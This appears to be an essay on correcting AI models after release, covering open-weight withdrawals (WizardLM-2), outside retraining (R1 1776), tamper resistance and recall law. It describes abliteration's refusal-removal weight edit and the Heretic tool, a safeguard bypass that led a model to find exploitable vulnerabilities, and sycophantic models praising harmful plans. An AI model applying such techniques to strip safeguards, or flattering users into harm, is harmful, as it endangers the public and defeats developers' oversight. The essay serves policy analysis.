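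W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The product rᵀW gives how much W writes along the refusal direction r, and the edit subtracts that component from W. If a layer used to add 3 units along r, it now adds 0, and its output in other directions stays the same. The person then saves the altered weights as a new model.

Abliteration used to take an expert. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a free program called Heretic now does it with two lines of instructions in as little as a few minutes. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

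Removing one of a model's traits can make the others dangerous. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some abliterated models, which have been modified to stop refusing requests, keep a "bubbly persona" and praise a user's idea of building a bomb. Their enthusiasm was presumably tolerable when they could still refuse harmful requests.

A correction to the original weights doesn't reach any of these descendants. Someone would have to repeat the compression, training or merge on the corrected version, and the developer often cannot tell whom to ask. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and existing methods do not handle merged models. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's behavior or weights, but many marks become undetectable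 after compression, further training or merging.

### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2

On April 15, 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers in Beijing released the WizardLM-2 family of models. They had built the largest on Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Within hours, Microsoft tried to withdraw the models by deleting the weights from GitHub and Hugging Face.

The team apologized the next day. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, it said it hadn't released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tested whether models could cause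 harm, such as by creating violent or disturbing content.

By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded within about a week that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment. The team had released the model under Apache 2.0, an irrevocable license that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so the people who re-uploaded it had at least a good argument that they were allowed to.

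More than two years later, WizardLM-2 is still circulating. One re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the month to late July 2026. Companies that run open models for paying customers also kept offering it. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024), in a version dated the day after the release, was still available in April 2026, and Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) was available in May 2026. People also download compressed copies, which are counted separately. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B iMat GGUF* had 1,787 downloads in a month in early 2025, while the hobbyist's version for two graphics cards had 5.

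Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same files every time it restarts, which inflates the count. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers for years. Someone who saved WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and has used it daily since adds nothing to the 2026 figure. A developer that publishes a corrected version also cannot tell from its download count how many people have stopped using the faulty one, because people can download the new version and keep the old.

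Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because nobody had tested it, but the model may have been harmless. OctoAI, a hosting company that had put the model online almost immediately, kept serving it and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an overall score of 98.33 (higher is better), compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model on which WizardLM-2 was built. WizardLM-2 passed on at least 96% of the prompts in every category.

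These results are only mildly reassuring. OctoAI was selling access to the model, and the unmodified Mixtral was easy to beat because it had not been trained to chat politely. The arithmetic is also suspect, because another comparison model's overall score, 92.93, is lower than its scores in all nine categories, which is impossible for an average.

When a developer withdraws a model, a host should find out what is wrong with it, as OctoAI did. It would have been more careful to stop serving the model until the results were in. OctoAI also noticed that the withdrawal increased demand, with Reddit users "clamoring for the model they presumed was toxic."

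### What developers say about irrevocability

OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not stop attackers from retraining the published models to do harm. It called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around the models and decide how to keep them safe.

OpenAI therefore itself tried the attack before publishing. It used its own training methods to make copies of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that even these copies fell short of its threshold for high capability. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, Sam Altman said in July 2025 that the models needed additional safety tests.

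Those worst-case tests covered dangerous abilities, but character matters too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, and reports that the model's personality resembles ChatGPT's. If a reward used to train both gave them the same fault, OpenAI could fix ChatGPT in a day but not the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI took the same approach to a newer pair of open models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which are meant for classifying content, not for conversation. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that OpenAI tested them as chatbots anyway, because anyone with the weights could use them that way. Testing a model outside its intended uses is sensible for any open release, since the developer cannot restrict the model to those uses.

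Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't think candor and testing are enough. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, he writes that OpenAI recognized long ago that open release was irresponsible and stopped doing it, but has now "caved under various pressures".

xAI has published the weights of at least two versions of Grok. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 as a 318 GB download. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes xAI's description of a model "not fine-tuned for any particular task", so it had no finished persona to correct. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2, the weights behind what Elon Musk called Grok 2.5. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reports that xAI described it as its best model of the previous year. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. A later release in 2026 that might sound like another Grok model was the code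 of a coding tool, which Willison (2026) explored, and not a set of weights.

xAI had replaced Grok 2 in its own products before the notorious episodes of 2025. Anyone who runs Grok 2 from the published weights writes their own system prompt, so the harmful edits to Grok's prompt could not have affected them. The weights of Grok 3 would be more revealing, because Grok 3 was xAI's current model when Grok began to bring up "white genocide". With those weights, outsiders could add and remove the suspect instructions themselves and see how much of the behavior came from the prompt.

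### Remedies after release

A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version. This works well for people who want the correction, and no other remedy gives them something better to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that hosting companies handle 60% of a model's use, businesses running it on their own servers handle 30%, and personal computers handle 10%. If 80% of the hosted use, 50% of the business use and 20% of the personal use moves to the new version, the correction reaches 65% of all use (48 + 15 + 2). If the hosting companies don't switch, it reaches 17%.

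The developer should therefore contact hosting companies first. They are few and easy to identify, and when one host switches versions, the model can change for thousands of customers overnight. But hosts, like OpenAI, have reason to keep a version fixed because customers have built products on it, and the WizardLM-2 listings show that some will keep offering a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

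A warning on the model's page takes almost no effort to add, but it misses people who downloaded the files before it was posted or got a compressed copy from somebody else. If some people find the fault attractive, the warning may also draw them to the model.

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model or limit access to it. Casper and colleagues report that such sites struggle to find all the models that break their rules, because there are so many. Removal would also be too drastic for some faults of character, such as excessive flattery, though a site might well remove a model that somebody had trained to recruit terrorists. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool Heretic, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if sites take abliterated models down.

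License terms can give a developer somewhat more control. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that commercial users of Grok 2 must follow xAI's guidelines and that anyone who redistributes it must credit xAI. A license could also require companies to install corrections within a month. The developer could enforce this against a well-known business, but hardly against a hobbyist whose copy it doesn't know about. A developer that released its model under Apache 2.0 cannot add the condition to copies it has already given away.

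Holders of the weights can also write a corrective system prompt themselves. This has the same limits as OpenAI's and xAI's patches, and users could override the correction more easily in gpt-oss. The Decoder reports that the gpt-oss models are less reliable than o4-mini, a comparable hosted model, at putting the system prompt ahead of a user's instructions.

### Repairs by other people

Someone other than the developer can change the weights and publish the result. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-model_stock* describes WizardLM-2 as having an "overly flowery and positive writing style", a habit that no toxicity test would catch. The person who made this modified version suppressed the habit by merging WizardLM-2 with other models from the Mixtral 8x22B family, including the original Mixtral.

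The merge required no training examples. The method, called Model Stock, combines the weights of a chosen base model with the average of the others:

w_new = (1 − t) × w_base + t × w_average

The base here was WizardLM-2. For each layer, the method sets a value t between 0 and 1, which is larger when the other models differ from the base in similar directions. As WizardLM-2's weights move toward the average, habits that only it has should fade, and abilities that all the models share should survive. This isn't guaranteed, because a model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

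According to the page, the merged model also did better than WizardLM-2 on intelligence tests, but the page gives no scores and no measurement of how flowery the writing still is. The maker published the recipe but did not expect to upload the full weights because of limited bandwidth. Anyone who wanted them would have to download the component models and repeat the merge.

The best-known repair by an outsider is R1 1776, from the AI search company Perplexity. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. But R1 avoided or slanted answers on subjects the Chinese government censors, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* explains.

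Perplexity could retrain R1 because it had the weights. According to eWeek, the company had experts identify about 300 sensitive topics, collected prompts that would bring out censored replies, and trained the model to answer them more openly. In one example, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and gave no financial forecast. The retrained version, R1 1776, analyzed the risks for Nvidia, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

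Perplexity tested the repair on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects in several languages. The company says in *R1 1776* that human annotators and AI judges measured how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized reply. Perplexity also checked that R1 1776 had kept its ability in math and reasoning.

This was a better test than most hobbyists' repairs get, but a count of evasive replies would not reveal whether direct answers, about Taiwan for example, were wrong or one-sided. Perplexity makes the much stronger claim that the result is "unbiased, accurate, and factual". To support it, someone would need to check the answers against reliable sources and test for overcorrection, for instance by asking matched questions about abuses by the Chinese and American governments and comparing how critical the replies are. The name R1 1776 refers to the year of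 the Declaration of Independence, which gives some reason to doubt that Perplexity was aiming for neutrality.

Perplexity also had to work without knowing exactly how the habit had arisen. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) note that DeepSeek published R1's weights but withheld its training data and crucial details of how it was trained. Perplexity could find the fault by asking the model questions, but it could not search the original examples and rewards as OpenAI did for goblins. Its retraining may have missed topics that nobody on its team thought to include.

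People can also disagree about whether R1 needed repair. DeepSeek presumably meant its model to comply with Chinese rules, so from its point of view Perplexity removed an intended behavior. The original R1 remains available to people who prefer it or don't know about Perplexity's version.

### Acting before release

Because these remedies are so weak, a developer's best chance to correct an open model is before publishing the weights. The developer has to test it more broadly than a hosted model, because users will run it without the developer's system prompt and in versions that other people have modified. A developer worried about flattery should test the model with no system prompt and with several that a business might write, then compress it to the sizes hobbyists use and test it again. The developer could also train a copy on a harmless task, such as summarizing invoices, to see whether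 the flattery comes back.

Few developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded open-weight language model of 2025 from each of ten organizations. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, mentioned testing the effects of tampering with the model. None mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't tell.

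#### Releasing in stages

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later. While the weights are private, the developer can learn from real conversations and still roll the model back. Users of GPT-4o exposed its flattery within a weekend, so even a few weeks of hosting would probably catch a fault that obvious. The goblin habit took several versions to become conspicuous and might have been missed.

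xAI's practice amounts to a long first stage, whether or not it intends this. By the time it published Grok 2, the model had been in use for many months. The disadvantage is that the public gets an older model, which matters to researchers and businesses that want open weights because they are close to the state of the art.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between publishing all the weights and publishing none. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its server, so that nobody could run the model without the server. The developer could then still withdraw the model, but generating each token would require communication between the user's machine and the server, which slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods for computing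 with encrypted weights are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

#### Training that resists tampering

Developers can try to build a good character into the weights so firmly that others cannot remove it, but so far this has not worked well. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of further training have repeatedly undone safety training. Researchers who propose stronger defenses often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack these defenses, the best ones last several hundred steps. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo its safety training.

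The claims are also hard to compare, because each research group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in safeguards inside the model but calls current approaches "early-stage and technically demanding".

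Filtering the pretraining data is more durable for some purposes. A model trained without text about dangerous viruses is hard to turn into an expert on them with a little extra training. But Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering does not give lasting protection against simple tendencies such as toxicity. The same is probably true of flattery, because it takes no specialist knowledge and is common in the millions of human conversations in the training data.

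Even if tamper resistance did work for character, it would hinder good changes as well as bad ones. If a developer released a model that flattered people, tamper resistance would make it harder for anyone else to train the flattery out. Perplexity could not have retrained R1 to change its answers on Taiwan if DeepSeek had made those answers tamper-resistant. Developers and nearly everyone else agree on what dangerous knowledge a model should lack, but people agree much less about character, so there is a better case for leaving character open to change.

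### The argument over openness and correction

The best argument for open weights is that a developer who can correct a model can also make it worse. Everyone who used Grok on X in May 2025 got the altered prompt at once and could not decline it. Someone with their own copy of a model decides which changes to accept. They can compare a new version with the old one on their own questions before switching, and keep the old one if the new one is worse. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, users who had built their work around that model could have kept it without asking OpenAI.

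People who have the weights can also study a model's character more deeply than outsiders can study a hosted model's. Lu and colleagues needed access to activations to find the assistant axis. Soligo and colleagues could trace Gemma's distress to its post-training, and then repair it, because Google publishes the weights from before and after that stage. Less of this is possible with Grok 2, because xAI did not publish its weights from before post-training, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry.

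Weidmann makes a political version of the argument. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what an AI may say, and he thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. Readers who reject his view of refusals can still accept that the companies have made bad decisions about their models' characters, since several have said so.

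These freedoms belong to whoever holds the weights, who is often not the person talking to the model. Most people will never run a 60-gigabyte model at home. They will use an app, and the company behind it will choose the model, the version and the prompt. These users will still depend on a distant company, and it may know much less about the model than the developer did.

Anyone is free to repair a model once its weights are published, but a repair also depends on someone noticing the fault, caring about it, and having the hardware and skill to fix it. A well-funded company worked on censorship in a famous model, but perhaps nobody will fix a slight tendency to agree too readily in a model that a small business has been running unattended since last year. A published repair also spreads no faster than a corrected release from the developer would, and it usually gets less publicity.

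Some people who hold copies of the weights will want the model to keep its fault. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* is an earlier member of the WizardLM family, retrained without the answers that contained "alignment / moralizing" so that others could add whatever values they liked. That choice was stated openly, and a novelist or security researcher could have good reasons to make it. A company that sells AI companions might also choose a model that flatters, because flattered customers keep paying. If the original developer later released a more honest version, the company would have a financial reason to ignore it.

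How much this matters depends on the fault. If a model keeps mentioning goblins or writes flowery prose, holders who dislike the habit can fix it, and the others do little harm by keeping it. Encouraging people to stop taking their medication is a far worse fault in a published model than in a hosted one, because the developer can stop the hosted model within a day, while the published one may go on giving that advice for years. Open weights protect people better than hosting does against a developer who makes a model worse on purpose. Since nobody can predict which of these problems a model will have, a developer that wants to publish should first host the model long enough to find its serious faults. It should also label each release clearly, so that users of an app can at least find out which version they are talking to.

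## When the law requires a correction

OpenAI and xAI decided when to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o and when to suspend Grok, respectively. Public authorities now want some control over such decisions. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories asked AI companies to adopt recall procedures for chatbots. The European Union's AI Act includes recall powers. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though not because of their character.

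### What a recall can mean

A company that recalls a toaster stops selling it, warns the people who bought it, and offers them a repair, a replacement or a refund. The developer of an AI model can take some of these steps without the others.

| Meaning of recall | Example | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping access | Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Harm already done, and users without a service they relied on |
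| Replacing the version | OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Old replies and memories in users' accounts |
| Warning users | The notices that the attorneys general requested | The fault itself |
| Retrieving copies | Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2, 2024 | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines recalling an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing a system only keeps it from reaching the market. A vendor that stopped selling a faulty hiring tool but let existing customers keep using it would have withdrawn the tool without recalling it.

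### The attorneys general's letter

The Attorneys General (2025) sent their letter on December 9 to 13 companies (counting Luka and its app Replika separately), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They linked chatbots to several deaths and to hospital stays for psychosis, and asked the companies to commit to 16 requests by January 16, 2026.

The third request was for recall procedures "with provable track records of success", for companies to use if they cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs. A footnote cited a recall checklist from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with unsafe household goods. The attorneys general also asked for safety tests before release, outside audits, a public log of incidents, and direct notice to users exposed to harmful outputs. They wanted companies to publish response times, and suggested 24 hours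 for high-risk outputs.

OpenAI's quick rollback of GPT-4o would have met some of these requests, but its blog posts did not directly notify the people who had talked to the faulty version. Direct notice is hard to give. OpenAI could message everyone who had used the April version, but that might be hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had come to no harm. To warn only those who had received dangerous replies, it would have to search private conversations. A user might also not believe the warning if the chatbot had convinced him that he was a divine messenger.

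The attorneys general also defined their terms very broadly. They counted an output as delusional if it was "either false or likely to mislead the user", and every chatbot sometimes produces such outputs. The recall request is narrower because it applies only to dangerous outputs, but a company would still have to guess how many dangerous outputs justify a recall.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains that joint letters like this one have no legal force but put on record that the companies were warned, which can help a state in a later lawsuit. The attorneys general of Texas and California did not sign the letter, though many of the companies are based in California.

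In their letter, the attorneys general cited enforceable state laws that require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products and refrain from deceptive practices. They wrote that a company could be liable for releasing a model and also for failing to fix it afterward. The law firm Fox Rothschild warns that businesses that only offer another company's chatbot to their customers may also be liable. Those businesses often cannot retrain the model, so they depend on its developer to correct it.

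The attorneys general cited OpenAI's post of May 2, 2025, to support their claim that user ratings can make a model sycophantic. OpenAI had written the post to explain its mistake, and seven months later law enforcement officials were using it to argue that the industry might be breaking the law. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. If states want developers to log incidents publicly, they may have to offer some protection to those that do.

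An attorney general who sues under a consumer protection law can usually ask for money and for an injunction, a court order to change what the company does. A court could easily order a company to stop offering a particular version of a model. An order to make a model less sycophantic would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides would argue over whether the company had obeyed it. The order would have to name a test and a passing score, and the test would also need to check for overcorrection.

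Two days after the letter, President Trump signed an executive order meant to preempt or penalize state AI rules that his administration considers burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. The attorneys general relied mostly on general laws about products and business practices, which are probably harder to challenge than a statute written for AI.

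### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules are binding, but the strictest ones do not apply to most chatbots. If the provider of a "high-risk" AI system has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, it must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 20*). It must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes.

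High-risk systems include tools for hiring, grading exams and assessing credit. A general chatbot that flatters people would not normally be high-risk, but a recruitment tool built on the same model could be. If the flattery led the tool to overrate candidates who praised themselves, its provider might have to act even though the fault was in another company's model.

This duty has not yet taken effect. The European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus in June 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* now gives the starting date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and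 argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for milder measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For such an evaluation, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model.

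Before the Commission requests a correction, the EU's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The 2024 text allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that do not comply with a request. That text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

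It is uncertain whether a fault of character could justify a recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. A habit of mentioning goblins plainly could not. The Commission would have a better case against a model that encouraged many people to stop taking their medication, but the developer would probably have rolled the model back before its dialogue with the Commission ended. The power is more likely to matter when a developer denies the fault or profits from it.

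The 2024 text of the Act exempts providers of open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk, but Article 93 makes no exception for them. The Commission could request the recall of an open-weight model, but the provider could only stop offering it, because nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. On June 12, the company received a government order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

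Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time, and a minute later the script received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. The withdrawal had taken a little over four and a half hours to reach him. That was much faster than the GPT-4o rollback, but Anthropic did not have to put another version in place.

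The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow finding and said the order had not given details of the concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

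According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable's users regained access the next day, more than 18 days after losing it. Users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer because Anthropic had not yet reconnected those platforms.

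The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, but it is less clear that the order was lawful. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to demand an export license by letter, without first consulting the public. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, a user receives only the model's answers, which may not count as a release of its technology. If they do not, the department had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

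This power would be even harder to use against a character flaw. Export rules cover information that people need to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, and a model that praises a bad business plan isn't providing that kind of information.

### Who decides what counts as a fault

The case for compulsory correction is that developers can profit from a flawed character. For example, a company that sells AI companions may profit from a model that flatters its customers. The customers may not realize that the model is harming them, and the people close to them, who may notice, have no contract with the company.

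However, a government that can order a correction must first decide what is wrong with the model, and it may object to the model's opinions. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors. In the United States, the Trump administration has issued an order against "woke" AI in the federal government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that the administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release, though the think tank has no evidence that this has happened. The James Madison Institute, also worried about government vetting, argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that useful concessions may be followed by limits on speech.

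Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it widely. The administration completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

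The letter from the attorneys general poses a milder form of the same risk. If any false or misleading output counts as delusional, officials have to judge what is true. Officials in different states might disagree about which of Grok's two answers on political violence was misleading, the one that declined to choose a side or the one that blamed the left.

Several proposals would place safeguards on the government's power to restrict AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing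 of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Temporary orders are well suited to correcting faults in a model's character. A regulator could suspend a model that was telling people to stop taking their medication, and the suspension would lapse within days unless a court extended it. The order should identify the dangerous replies and the test the model must pass, but let the developer choose how to fix the model. If officials wrote the new system prompt, they would be dictating the model's replies, as an unnamed xAI employee did in May 2025, but with legal authority. Publishing prompts, as xAI does, would help the public notice such an instruction, but it would not reveal a demand that the developer had met through training.

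Governments could require tests and notices with much less risk to free expression. The law can make a developer publish its sycophancy scores and tell users when it has withdrawn a faulty version without making it adopt anyone's opinions. For a model with a political slant, the law should perhaps require nothing more, because people who know about the slant can choose another model, and officials have too much to gain from correcting the slant themselves.
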